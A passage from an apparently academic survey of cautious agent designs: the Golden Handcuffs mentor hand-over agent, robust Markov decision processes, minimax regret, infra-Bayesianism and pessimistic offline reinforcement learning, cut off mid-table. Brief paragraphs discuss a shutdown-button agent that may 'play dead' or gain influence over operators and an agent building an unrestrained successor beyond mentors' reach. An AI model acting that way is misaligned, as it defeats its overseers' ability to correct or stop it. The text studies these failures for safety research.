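To get the total, add up these combinations for every ordinary world and every program that halts at this moment. Let *m* be the probability that a program made of random bits halts exactly here. This is at least 2^(−k), where *k* is the moment's stopping complexity. If the connecting program is *c* bits long, the agent gives a probability of at least 2^(−c) × m to −L forever. Without the disaster, the most it can expect is 1, so its best possible value is at most

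1 − (L + 1) × 2^(−c) × m.

This is −1 or less whenever m is at least 2^(c + 1) ÷ (L + 1).

The same limit applies to an action that would bring about the moment. If another action is worth more than −1, the agent prefers it. If none is, a mentor chooses. Either way, the agent doesn't cause the event itself.

Suppose a 20-bit program can halt at the first crossing and the connecting program takes 10 bits. The robot then gives at least a 2⁻³⁰ chance, about one in a billion, to disaster on the bridge. Its response depends on L:

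- With L = one million, this fear lowers the value of crossing by only about 0.001, so it may not stop the robot.
- With L = one billion, crossing is worth at most about 0.07. A robot that expects 0.7 from the road stays there without a mentor's help.
- With L above about 2.1 billion, crossing is worth less than −1. The robot will not cross by itself even if every other option looks almost as bad.

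### How large L has to be

Ebtekar and Cohen state the guarantee for any event that a program can recognise when it happens. If the shortest such program has *K* bits and

L ≥ 2^(K + C),

then the agent never causes the event before a mentor has caused it. The constant C covers the connecting program and similar overheads. It depends on the choice of universal machine but not on the event. As with the 2020 agent, the designer only has to judge how complicated the worst disasters are to recognise.

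If a mentor does cause a catastrophe of this kind, the agent hands over control immediately afterwards, because the moment just after the event is also easy to describe. The mentor can then take precautions, including shutting the agent down. If the mentors are simple programs, the result also implies that, for large enough L, the agent never takes an action that every mentor would rule out.

A single demonstration may not be enough for the agent to cause the event itself. It can cause the *n*th occurrence only if n × log²(n + 1) exceeds L ÷ 2^(K + C), with the logarithm in base 2. If L is 1,024 times the minimum, the mentors have to cause at least the first 37 occurrences, so the robot would have to watch at least 37 safe crossings of a sound bridge before it could cross alone.

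### The price of a larger L

Each extra bit in the description of the worst disaster doubles the L that the designer needs. A larger L also makes false alarms more expensive. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps on which the agent hands over for safety is at most

L × ln(1/w) ÷ (1 − γ),

where *w* is the prior weight of the true environment.

The bound exists because the agent can't keep expecting losses that never come. Each step without a loss shifts weight towards hypotheses that did not predict one. The probabilities the agent assigns, before each step, to a loss on that step add up to at most ln(1/w) on average over its whole life. For w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ that is about 69. But with L = one million, a probability of around one in a million can be enough to trigger a hand-over, so a total of 69 could allow a very large number of hand-overs. Dividing by 1 − γ accounts for feared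 losses further in the future.

With these values and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1,000,000 × 69.3 ÷ 0.01, or about 7 billion steps. At one decision per second, that is about 220 years of hand-overs. The agent would reach this bound only if its fear stayed close to the trigger for billions of steps.

The table shows how the ceiling rises with the complexity of the events that the guarantee covers.

| Largest K + C covered | L | Ceiling on safety hand-overs (steps) |
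|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 7 million |
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 7 billion |
| 40 bits | about 10¹² | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 bits | about 10³⁰ | 9 × 10³³ |

Twenty bits is less than three characters of ordinary text, and the constant C uses up some of those bits. An L of one million therefore guarantees protection only against events that are extremely simple to recognise. It may still deter the agent from causing many other events, because the proof includes only some of the hypotheses that predict disaster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. A large L also gives an outsider's threats more influence over the agent's choices.

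### How well the agent performs

Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor. Over the first *T* steps, the expected number of steps on which its value is at least a chosen margin ε below the best mentor's grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε). Ignoring the ε in the exponent, a thousand times as many steps produce at most about a hundred times as many of these shortfalls, so the fraction of steps with one falls to about a tenth or less. The total size of all shortfalls, called the regret, is roughly T^(5/6) by the same analysis, which is still sublinear.

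The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing the losses from the agent's uncorrected mistakes about the mentors against the losses from following mentors who may be worse than its own policy. Giving the mentors more frequent turns corrects the mistakes sooner, but the agent spends more time following the mentors. A frequency of 1 ÷ t^(1/3) makes both losses grow at about the same rate.

As with the 2020 agent, this comparison starts from the agent's current position and ignores any earlier disaster.

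The full bound on the squared shortfalls also depends on L, through a term proportional to L² × T^(2/3). With a single mentor, L = one million and the same γ and *w* as before, the bound improves on the trivial limit of 1 per step only after about 2 × 10⁴³ steps. With L = 9, this falls to about 45 trillion. These figures are also upper limits, and the agent could learn much faster, but the theorem gives a designer no reason to expect good performance within any realistic lifetime. Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments, but they think some will be needed to find out whether any L is both safe and useful in real tasks.

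### What changes from the 2020 agent

Golden Handcuffs has the stronger safety guarantee. The 2020 proof compares one disaster hypothesis with the true environment, so its guarantee can fail if that environment loses too much weight. The new proof compares disaster hypotheses with everything that still fits the agent's experience, so its guarantee holds on every history and the condition on L no longer depends on *w*.

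In an earlier example, where the true model had a weight of 0.01 and the designer accepted a 1% chance of failure, the 2020 agent could leave out at most one ten-millionth of its total weight. For Golden Handcuffs, if a disaster hypothesis takes ten more bits to describe than the ordinary one, an L of about 2,000 is enough, whatever the true model's weight. That weight still affects how often the agent may hand over and how quickly it learns.

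### Approximating the agent

Like AIXI, Golden Handcuffs is incomputable. Cohen and Hutter's limits on time and memory could restrict the prior to events a computer can recognise quickly, but the algorithm would still be very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope neural networks, which may approximate this kind of prediction, could provide a practical version.

Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, studies what such a network would have to achieve. He assumes that it learns from episodes drawn from the ideal mixture, and measures how much worse its predictions are than the mixture's, in bits per episode. If the designer knows an upper limit on the error in the network's value estimates, raising the hand-over threshold by that amount ensures that the agent never skips a hand-over the ideal agent would make, but the agent also sometimes hands over when the ideal agent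 would not.

A large L makes this hard, because an error in a probability becomes an error in value up to L + 1 times as large. If L is one million, Suwandi's bound guarantees a value error below 0.1 only when the network's predictions are within about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits of the ideal. This assumes that the agent meets each situation no more often than it appeared in the training data. The prediction error can also be a thousand times the average in a situation that arises in one episode out of a thousand, and the unfamiliar situations where a hand-over matters most tend to be rare.

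Training may also fail to produce the pessimistic predictions that the design relies on, because the training score does not depend on predictions about situations absent from the data. In one of Suwandi's examples, a safe action is rewarded half the time. Another is rewarded 90% of the time, but the network predicts 10%. If the data contain only the safe action, the network has no training error, and an agent that relies on it never tries the better action. An overly optimistic prediction would be just as hard to detect from the training score, and could send the robot across a rotten bridge. If the ideal agent gives disaster a probability of one in a billion, only about one training episode in a billion would contain it, and real-world data would contain no reward of −L.

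It also isn't enough for an approximate agent to copy the ideal agent's hand-over decisions. Suwandi constructs a case in which an approximate agent does this and still fails to avoid an event that the ideal agent avoids, because the two can choose different actions when neither hands over.

### Good novelty, mentors and successors

The safety theorem also covers good outcomes that have never happened before, so the agent will not bring about an easily recognised outcome that requires abilities no mentor has, however valuable it is. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, if formal verification can establish that they are safe. As with the 2020 agent, the guarantee depends on the mentors never causing the catastrophe themselves.

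The Golden Handcuffs agent plans as if it will stay in control and never yield to a mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen compare this with an older proposal for a shutdown button, in which the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. That agent has no reason to protect the button. If it learns that its operators expect the button to work and would scrap the agent otherwise, it may "play dead" when they press the button, or try to gain influence over them. Ebtekar and Cohen expect Golden Handcuffs to be more robust, because the agent's own predictions trigger the hand-over and a mentor can then redirect the agent or shut it down.

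The hand-over does not restrain other machines, though. The agent might build an unrestrained successor, which a mentor who later took control of the original could be unable to stop. Building a successor for the first time would be unprecedented, so the theorem rules it out if a short enough program can recognise it. But a successor could be ordinary-looking software or instructions to someone else, and a program that recognised all such cases might be too long for any practical L to cover.

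## Planning for the worst case: robust decision processes and their excess caution

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent and the earlier one by Cohen and Hutter both require their designers to choose a prior. Operations researchers have an older method that needs no prior. The planner lists the models it considers possible, usually from data or engineering judgement, and applies the maximin rule to the whole list without assigning probabilities. The designer has to decide only whether a disaster belongs on the list, not how likely it is. However, the usual way of making the calculation fast also adds combinations of disasters that nobody expects.

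### The robust Bellman equation

An ordinary planner treats its estimates of the transition probabilities as exact, although optimal policies can be very sensitive to errors in them (El Ghaoui and Nilim, 2005). Choosing the best-looking option makes the problem worse. A robot that compares ten bridges and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk will tend to pick one whose risk it has underestimated. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, call this the optimizer's curse and note that in a sequential problem the error lasts for the whole planning period.

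A *robust Markov decision process* replaces the single set of estimates with an ambiguity set, and the planner applies maximin to that set. Research on such problems began in the 1970s, but Ou and Bi credit the modern form to Garud Iyengar and to El Ghaoui and Nilim, who independently showed in 2005 how to solve these problems one step at a time.

Ordinary planning does this with the *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of each state in terms of the states that may follow it. In the robust version, *s* is the current state, *a* an action, *s′* a possible next state, and P(s, a) the set of possible probability distributions over next states:

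V(s) = max over a of { min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) × [(1 − γ) × r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] }.

For each action, the planner finds the distribution that gives the lowest value, then picks the action whose lowest value is highest. *Robust value iteration* starts with a guess for every V, substitutes the guesses into the right-hand side to get better ones, and repeats this until the values converge.

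Suppose that 2 out of 1,000 crossings of a windy footbridge by other robots ended in the river. The best estimate of the risk is 0.2% per crossing. A safe crossing earns 1, a fall earns 0 for ever, the road earns 0.7, and γ is 0.99. Starting from V = 0.7, the value of crossing once and then carrying on is

(1 − p) × (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.7) = (1 − p) × 0.703,

where *p* is the risk of a fall. For p = 0.2%, this comes to 0.7016, slightly more than the road, so an ordinary planner crosses. Further rounds of value iteration raise its value to about 0.83. A robust planner that allows for a risk of up to 0.6% gets 0.699 and takes the road.

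The 0.6% figure comes from a common way of building the set. Wiesemann's *Robust and Data-Driven Markov Decision Processes* keeps every model that explains the recorded data almost as well as the best-fitting one. The designer chooses the cut-off so that, with enough data, the set contains the true model with a given probability, such as 95%. For 2 falls in 1,000 crossings, the 95% set runs from about 0.03% to 0.6%. For 20 falls in 10,000 crossings, its upper end drops to about 0.3%, and the robust planner crosses too.

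This works only if the records cover every action. If no robot has ever crossed, every risk from 0% to 100% fits the data equally well, so the set contains them all and the worst-case value of crossing is 0. The robot then takes the road as long as doing so has any value above 0, and further trips by road don't shrink the set.

A robust planner takes full account of every model in its set, however improbable, and ignores all others. A disaster to which a Bayesian agent would give one chance in a billion can therefore paralyse it. If the designer left the disaster out of the set, the planner can be as reckless as an agent that gives the disaster a prior of zero.

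### Rectangular sets

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action, as if an adversary chose the transition probabilities. In an *(s, a)-rectangular* set, the adversary can combine any allowed choice for one state and action with any allowed choices for the others. For example, if the risks of two bridges can each vary independently between two limits, the allowed pairs of risks fill a rectangle. In an *s-rectangular* set, the choices for different actions in the same state can be linked, but the choices for different states are still independent.

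Suppose two footbridges lead out of town, and the designer knows that exactly one is rotten. Any (s, a)-rectangular set that contains both possibilities also contains a model in which both bridges are rotten, so each crossing has a worst-case value of 0. An s-rectangular set can leave that model out, and the robot can then choose a bridge by coin toss and get a worst-case value of 0.5, as in Kosoy's pair of worlds.

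Ou and Bi attribute the difference to what the adversary knows. With an (s, a)-rectangular set, the adversary sees which bridge the robot has chosen and then makes that one rotten. With an s-rectangular set, the adversary has to commit before the robot's coin toss decides the bridge. This makes the robot less cautious, but the best policy may require random choices. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, notes that randomized policies can be hard to explain to practitioners, for example when the actions are medical treatments.

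With either kind of set, value iteration still works because the adversary's problem splits into a small problem for each state. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) presents a method that solves a broad class of these problems several orders of magnitude faster than commercial software, and often takes only a logarithmic factor longer than ordinary planning.

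Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case value of a fixed policy is NP-hard in general, a result Ho and colleagues credit to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2013). Hidden facts, such as which suppliers sold rotten timber, may weaken some bridges and strengthen others, so the adversary can't make every bridge as bad as possible at once. It has to search through the combinations, as the robot had to at the 50 junctions. Ou and Bi prove the result by turning a standard logic problem that involves the same kind of search into a robust decision process.

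If the set isn't rectangular, the best policy may also depend on the robot's history, because crossing one bridge safely can be evidence about another, for instance if they share a supplier. A rectangular set discards this connection. That is a serious loss for an agent that fears an untried action, because such connections would let it correct the fear without taking the risk.

A more flexible type of set is unlikely to be as convenient. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the two rectangular types are the only ones for which equations like Bellman's work for all rewards.

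### Where worst-case planning helps

Wiesemann reports an experiment with the cart-pole task, a standard test in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole balanced. A run ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart goes too far from the centre. Planning with an accurate model of 50,625 states kept the pole up for 32.67 seconds per run. The other results show what happened when the model was worse:

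| Source of error | Ordinary planning | Robust planning |
|---|---|---|
| Coarser model with 10,000 states | 2.45 seconds | 15.77 seconds |
| Transition probabilities estimated from data | 4.68 seconds | 15.76 seconds |

The robust planner kept the pole up almost half as long as a planner with the accurate model in both cases, and more than six times as long as the ordinary planner when the model was coarse. But the pole falls if the cart does nothing, so the planner had no safe action it could repeat forever. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a robust planner gives up when it can avoid a possibly dangerous action altogether.

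Worst-case planning can also avoid a large possible loss while giving up little average return. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe an example by Matthias Heger with two policies. One returns 311 + 2γ on average but may return as little as 44 + 2γ. The other always returns 310 + 2γ. An agent that considers only the worst outcome picks the second, giving up 1 unit on average to avoid a possible shortfall of 266.

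### Where the excess caution comes from

Heger also proposed a learning rule based on worst outcomes. After each step, the agent replaces its estimate for the action it took with the smaller of the old estimate and the value implied by the latest result, so the estimate can fall but never rise. If a gust once blows the robot off a path, that path keeps its low value no matter how many safe trips follow.

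Chris Gaskett tested this rule in 2003 in a simulated world with a cliff and chance events. According to García and Fernández, he found that its extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. He proposed a milder rule, which values the next state at

(1 − β) × value of the best action there + β × value of the worst action there.

With β = 0.5, his agent was about as pessimistic as Heger's, but it sometimes reached the goal, which Heger's did not. (This β is unrelated to the one in Cohen and Hutter's agent.)

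Heger's rule assumes the worst luck, whereas a robust decision process assumes the worst model but still averages over luck within it. If a gust has a 1% chance in that model, the process gives it a weight of 1%. The process can still become far too cautious, as the example of a longer route shows.

Suppose the robot can reach a valuable depot by crossing ten footbridges in a row. The designer knows only that each crossing has a failure chance between 1% and 10%. In a rectangular set, the adversary can choose 10% for all ten, so the worst-case chance of failure is

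1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

Now suppose maintenance records also show that the ten chances average at most 2%. They can then add up to at most 20 percentage points. The adversary does the most damage by putting 10% on one bridge, 2% on another and 1% on each of the remaining eight. The worst-case chance of failure becomes

1 − 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.99⁸ = 19%.

If reaching the depot is worth 1, a fall is worth 0 and the short delay doesn't matter, the route has a worst-case value of 0.35 with the rectangular set and 0.81 with the limit on the average. A robot that can earn 0.7 by road would refuse the route with the rectangular set and take it with the limit on the average, although the range for each bridge is the same in both cases.

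The rectangular set is too large here because it leaves out what the designer knows about the bridges as a group. This effect can grow with the number of quantities the designer is unsure about. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, compare a ball, which limits the total error in all the estimates together, with the smallest box around it, which limits each error separately. With two quantities, the ball is a circle that fills 79% of the square around it. With ten, it fills only 0.25% of the box. Most of the box lies near its corners, where many estimates are badly wrong at once, and the adversary can choose those cases.

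The planner also ignores how unlikely such a corner is. If each bridge independently had a 5% chance of being at the 10% end of its range, the chance that all ten were there would be about 1 in 10 trillion, but the planner would still act as if they were.

Kumar and colleagues argue that large errors in every direction at once are very unlikely. Whether that holds for the ten bridges depends on what causes the errors. If all ten come from the same batch of timber, the chance that they are all at the bad end could be 5% instead of 1 in 10 trillion, and it would be sensible to plan for that corner. The designer therefore needs to ask whether the estimates could all be wrong for the same reason before removing the corner from the set.

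### Coupled sets and limits on the number of errors

The limit on the average is an example of a *coupled* set, in which a choice for one state restricts the choices for others. Another way to couple the bridges is to limit how many may depart from their normal risk. Grand-Clément's lecture notes call one version of this idea "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice". If the normal risk is 1%, the restrictions lead to these results for the ten-bridge route:

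| What the adversary may choose | Worst-case chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Any risk from 1% to 10% on every bridge | 65% |
| Up to 10% on at most two bridges, 1% on the rest | 25% |
| Any risks from 1% to 10% that average at most 2% | 19% |
| Up to 10% on one bridge, 1% on the rest | 18% |
| 1% on every bridge | 10% |

For a fixed route that crosses each bridge once, limiting the number of bad bridges adds little computation. The planner includes a count of the bad bridges so far in the state, and can then find the worst case one bridge at a time. This count is no longer enough if the robot visits the same bridge repeatedly, because the adversary has to make the same choice for that bridge each time.

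Both methods depend on a number that the designer has to justify. If the records are misleading and each of the ten bridges has a 10% risk, a robot that trusts the 2% average will take a route that fails 65% of the time. The limit on the average has excluded the true model from the set, and the robot may not observe anything that reveals this before it sets out.

In larger problems, coupling also makes planning harder. Kumar and colleagues found that the general hardness proof doesn't apply when the set limits the total error under certain standard measures of distance. They treat the coupled set as a union of infinitely many rectangular ones, each dividing the permitted error differently among the states and actions, and look for the most damaging division. Their algorithms evaluate a given policy much faster than brute force but don't restore the Bellman equation, so the planner has to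 find a good policy by repeated small adjustments.

Some coupled sets are easy to plan with but don't reduce caution. In a *factor model*, a few hidden factors, such as the weather or the quality of the timber, determine all the transition probabilities. Grand-Clément and colleagues studied a widely used version in which the factors vary independently. When rewards don't depend on the next state, it is almost as easy to solve as a rectangular problem, and it may describe the designer's knowledge better. But they proved that every policy then has the same worst-case value as it would with the smallest rectangular set containing the factor model, so the robot is just as cautious.

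### Bringing probabilities back

A Bayesian designer can shrink the set to a *credible set*, which covers only, say, 95% of the posterior probability, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does. For the ten bridges, suppose the designer thinks each risk is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1% and 10%, independently of the others. The designer is then 95% sure that the chance of failure on the whole route is below about 51%. A credible set made up of those cases has a worst case of about 51%, compared with 65% for the rectangular set.

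If the designer instead believes that all ten bridges share one unknown risk, the same calculation gives about 63%. The beliefs about any single bridge are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed connection between the bridges. Unlike sets built only from records, credible sets can also include useful judgements about actions that nobody has tried. But the designer has to choose a prior again, including a prior for how the dangers are related.

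*Soft robustness* keeps the whole set but lets the worst case count for only part of the value:

(1 − λ) × average value + λ × worst-case value,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. This is less cautious than maximin when the possible loss is moderate. When the loss is very large, even a small λ can decide the matter. Suppose the robot gives a rotten bridge a weight of 0.0001, the loss *L* is 999 per step, and the road is worth 0.5. Crossing then has an average value of 0.9 and a worst-case value of −999. With λ = 0.001, the combined value is about −0.1, and the robot stays on the road. The effect is the same as raising its weight on rot from 0.0001 to about 0.0011, which is above the break-even weight of 0.0005. The designer therefore has to compare λ with the break-even weight, just as with a prior.

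Klima and Kaisers (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, define such a weight more concretely, as the small probability that a different and possibly hostile controller takes over at each step. Their agent learns as if this could happen, so it can prepare for a rare event it has never experienced, provided the designer has modelled it. As the assumed probability goes to zero, the agent's policy approaches the ordinary optimum. In their experiments, which covered only dangers the designer had thought of, the method did better than the alternatives both early in training and after learning had settled, and small errors in the model did little harm.

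### Minimax regret

Maximin ranks policies only by their worst possible result, regardless of how much the agent could gain. Suppose crossing a bridge is worth 0 if it is rotten and 1 if it is sound. A maximin robot stays on a road worth 0.1, although by crossing it risks losing only 0.1 and could gain 0.9. Under *minimax regret*, the agent chooses the policy whose largest regret over the set is smallest. A robot using this rule leaves the road worth 0.1, because its regret could reach 0.9 if it stayed but only 0.1 if it crossed. It stays on a road worth 0.7, where its regret could reach 0.7 if it crossed but only 0.3 if it stayed.

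With just these two models, the rule leads to the same choices as a Bayesian prior that gives each of them 50%. The robot can do better still if it may choose at random. On the 0.7 road, it should cross with a probability of 30%. Its expected regret is then 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 if the bridge is rotten and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 if it is sound. The probability of crossing equals the break-even weight, and this also holds for other values of the road and the loss. The robot has to make this random choice once and keep to it, because if it chose again before every trip, it would have a 97% chance of crossing at least once in ten trips.

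Minimax regret is harder to compute, because the planner has to compare each policy with the best policy for every model, and these comparisons can't be made separately for each state even when the set is rectangular. An improbable model with large rewards can also determine the choice. If the set includes a model in which the crossing leads to a treasure worth 1,000 per step, the robot's regret for staying on the road could exceed 999. It will then cross, however improbable the treasure is, unless crossing could lead to comparable regret under another model.

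### Infra-Bayesianism

*Infra-Bayesianism*, developed by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, combines maximin with learning. It is meant for agents whose hypotheses can't completely describe the world, if only because the world contains the agent itself and other equally complex systems. A hypothesis may give probabilities for some questions and leave others open. Economists call uncertainty without probabilities *Knightian uncertainty*. The agent averages over outcomes using the probabilities it has, and assumes the worst about the questions left open.

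Updating such beliefs takes some care, because applying Bayes' rule to each model separately can make an agent abandon a plan that was best at the start. Suppose a sensor shows green on 90% of days if a bridge is sound, but on only 10% if it is rotten. The road earns 0.7 on red days and 0.5 on green days, when there is more traffic. Crossing a sound bridge earns 1 and crossing a rotten one earns 0. Before a single trip, the robot can compare two plans:

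| Plan | Value if sound | Value if rotten | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross on green, take the road on red | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Always take the road | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

Crossing on green has the better worst case. But once the sensor shows green, a robot that discards everything about red days calculates a worst-case value of 0 for crossing and 0.5 for the road, so it takes the road. Its calculation leaves out that green was unlikely if the bridge was rotten.

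The infra-Bayesian update keeps this information. Aryal and colleagues represent each model by a probability distribution, a scale and an offset. The scale records how likely the model made the observations, and the offset stores the value the agent would have received if something else had happened. After a green reading, the "sound" model has a scale of 0.9 and an offset of 0.07, which is the 10% chance of red times 0.7. The "rotten" model has a scale of 0.1 and an offset of 0.63. Crossing is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.07 = 0.97 under the "sound" model and 0.1 × 0 + 0.63 = 0.63 under the "rotten" one. These are the figures from the original plan, so the robot keeps to it.

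Evidence can therefore reduce the influence of a frightening model without the agent assigning that model a prior probability. But, as with Bayes' rule, an agent that travels by road learns nothing about a crack that is invisible from the bank.

An infra-Bayesian agent may also never learn. In one of Aryal and colleagues' experiments, a slot machine has two arms whose chances of paying out can change at every step, possibly in response to the agent. The first arm's chance lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always pulls the second arm because its lower limit is higher, even if the first arm keeps paying more. This is sensible if an opponent controls the machine and may be trying to lure the agent into switching, but if nobody does, the agent ignores useful evidence for ever. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed chances would also start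 with the second arm, so the maximin rule isn't needed to explain that first choice.

### The trap bandit

Aryal and colleagues' trap bandit allows a more direct comparison. The better of its two arms may carry a small risk of losing 1,000. The maximin agent does not assign a probability to the risk, but it uses Bayes' rule to learn which arm pays more often.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
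|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Maximin | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% prior risk | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% prior risk | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Maximin | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% prior risk | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls in which each pull of the trapped arm adds an average of 9.6 to the regret. In the mostly risky setting, the maximin agent's median regret of 9.6 therefore corresponds to one such pull, which it can easily make before it knows which arm is which. In its worst 5% of runs, it pulled the trapped arm about 15 times or more, probably because early luck made that arm look like the poorer and therefore safer one.

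The misinformed Bayesian agent's median corresponds to about 64 pulls of the trapped arm. At a 1% risk per pull, half of all agents that kept pulling would have their first catastrophe within 69 pulls, so the results fit an agent that pulls until its first catastrophe and then stops. Choosing actions by posterior sampling didn't help much, as 64.5% of runs still had a catastrophe. With the correct 99% prior, posterior sampling raised the catastrophe rate from 4% to 7.5%, because the agent sometimes acted on the hypothesis that the world was safe.

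The comparison depends heavily on the 1% prior. Once an agent knows which arm gives the higher reward, that arm is worth 0.7 per pull in a safe world and, judging by the regret figures, about −9.3 in a risky one. The other arm is worth 0.3 in both. If *w* is the weight on a risky world, the better arm has an expected value of 0.7 − 10*w*, which falls to 0.3 when *w* is 4%. A Bayesian agent with a prior of 5% would therefore have avoided the trapped arm much as the maximin agent did, even though 5% is still far from the true 99%.

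A designer can use the same 4% to decide whether to use maximin. Over 100 pulls, always choosing the poorer arm gives an expected regret of 40 in a safe world, while always choosing the better arm gives 960 in a risky one. Maximin therefore does better on average only if more than 4% of worlds are risky. Minimax regret would hardly change the agent's behaviour here, since it would choose the better arm on only about 4% of pulls. This limits expected regret to 38.4 in either world, compared with a maximum of 40 under maximin.

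The maximin agent can do without this estimate only because Aryal and colleagues told it that the better arm might be trapped. If its list of possible worlds had included only safe ones, it would have pulled that arm, as the misinformed Bayesian agent did, and none of its models would have allowed for the first catastrophe.

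## Penalising untried actions when learning from recorded data

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from a fixed record of past actions, observations and rewards, and can't try anything itself until training ends. Designers use it where experiments would be dangerous, for example by training agents on hospital records or logs of human driving. The record rarely covers everything the agent could do, so the agent has to estimate the value of some actions from little or no data.

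### Why rarely recorded actions look good

Suppose the record contains 10,000 trips by road, with an average reward of 0.7, and one trip on each of 20 other routes, whose true average is 0. Individual rewards vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. There is a 99.6% chance that at least one of the 20 trips earned more than 0.7, and the best of them earns about 1.9 on average. An agent that picks the route with the highest recorded average will therefore almost certainly choose one whose true average is 0.

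*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this a spurious correlation because the same lucky data produce the estimate and determine the choice. It is a form of the optimizer's curse. An agent that could act would discover the mistake within a few trips, but an offline agent keeps its false estimate.

If the recorded data contains no examples of an action, a neural network still estimates the action's value by extrapolating. The agent values each state by the action with the highest estimate there, so one overestimate can also raise the values of all the states that lead to that state.

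### Two standard penalties

One correction lowers the estimated values directly. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) works with Q(s, a), the estimated value of taking action *a* in state *s* and following the agent's policy afterwards. Ordinary training minimises the error in fitting Q to the record. The conservative version minimises

fitting error + α × (average Q of the actions the agent might choose − average Q of the recorded actions),

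where α sets the strength of the penalty. As the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, the fitting error anchors the values of recorded actions, so the penalty mostly pushes down the others. With a suitable α, the estimated value of the agent's policy is a lower bound on its true value.

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a formula for how much the penalty lowers an action's estimated value. For a single decision and a policy that always takes the same action, the reduction is α(1/*b* − 1), where α is the penalty's weight and *b* is the share of the record in which that action appears. If 1% of recorded trips cross the footbridge and 99% take the road, then with α = 0.01 the estimate falls by 0.99 for crossing and by about 0.0001 for the road.

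This penalty depends on how rare an action is in the recorded data, not on whether it is dangerous. In the same paper's tests with two simulated walking robots, conservative Q-learning did worse as more random data was mixed with the expert data. This may be because good actions became rarer. Under the formula, if a good action's share of the data falls from 50% to 10%, its penalty grows ninefold.

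The other correction is for agents that learn a model of the environment and train inside it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its general form as

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a),

where *u* measures the model's uncertainty and λ is the strength of the penalty. Designers usually train an *ensemble*, a group of separate models fitted to the same record, and use the disagreement among their predictions as *u*.

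Suppose a share *w* of the ensemble predicts that the bridge is rotten and worth 0, and the rest predict that it is sound and worth 1. The average prediction is 1 − w, and the standard deviation *u* is √(w(1 − w)). Without a penalty, the robot leaves the road worth 0.7 for the bridge if *w* is below the break-even weight of 30%. With λ = 1, it takes the bridge only if *w* is below about 6%. But if every model in the ensemble predicts a sound bridge, *u* is zero and no value of λ will stop the robot from crossing.

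*MOPO* (2020), an early method of this kind, comes with a guarantee that the agent will do about as well as any policy that keeps to situations where the model's uncertainty is small. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO to train controllers for real robots. However, *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the recorded data contains it.

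Some methods treat unfamiliar actions as traps. In MOReL, any action on which the models disagree too much sends the simulated agent permanently to a state with a large penalty. Other methods never consider unrecorded actions. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) prove in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that this amounts to solving a robust decision process in which every unrecorded action may bring the worst possible reward forever. The dogmatic prior deters the agent in much the same way, but here the recorded data determine which actions the agent avoids.

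### The case for pessimism and its limits

Jin and colleagues subtract a margin from each estimate, chosen so that, with high probability, no estimate is wrong by more than its margin. The agent then picks the action with the highest reduced estimate. In a bandit, the guarantee takes three steps:

1. The chosen action is worth at least its reduced estimate.
2. That estimate is at least as high as the reduced estimate of the truly best action, or the agent would have chosen the best action instead.
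3. The best action's reduced estimate is at most two margins below its true value, one for the possible error and one for the subtraction.

The agent therefore loses at most twice the margin of the best action, however poorly the record covers the bad ones.

For the 21 routes, a margin of about 3.5 ÷ √n is enough for 95% confidence, where *n* is the number of recorded trips. Subtracting the margin reduces the road's estimate to about 0.67, so a route with one trip would need a recorded reward above 4.1 to beat it. If the road is the best route, the agent loses at most 0.07. If one of the other routes is best, the guarantee only limits the loss to about 7, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1 when all the true averages lie between 0 and 1.

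Jin and colleagues extend this argument to decisions over many steps, where the bound adds up the margins along the path of the best policy. They prove that no method can have a much better worst-case guarantee in environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

That result doesn't make pessimism better than its alternatives. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compared three rules for bandits. The pessimistic rule subtracts a margin, the greedy rule uses the plain average, and the optimistic rule adds a margin. Which of them is best depends on the criterion:

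| Criterion | Result |
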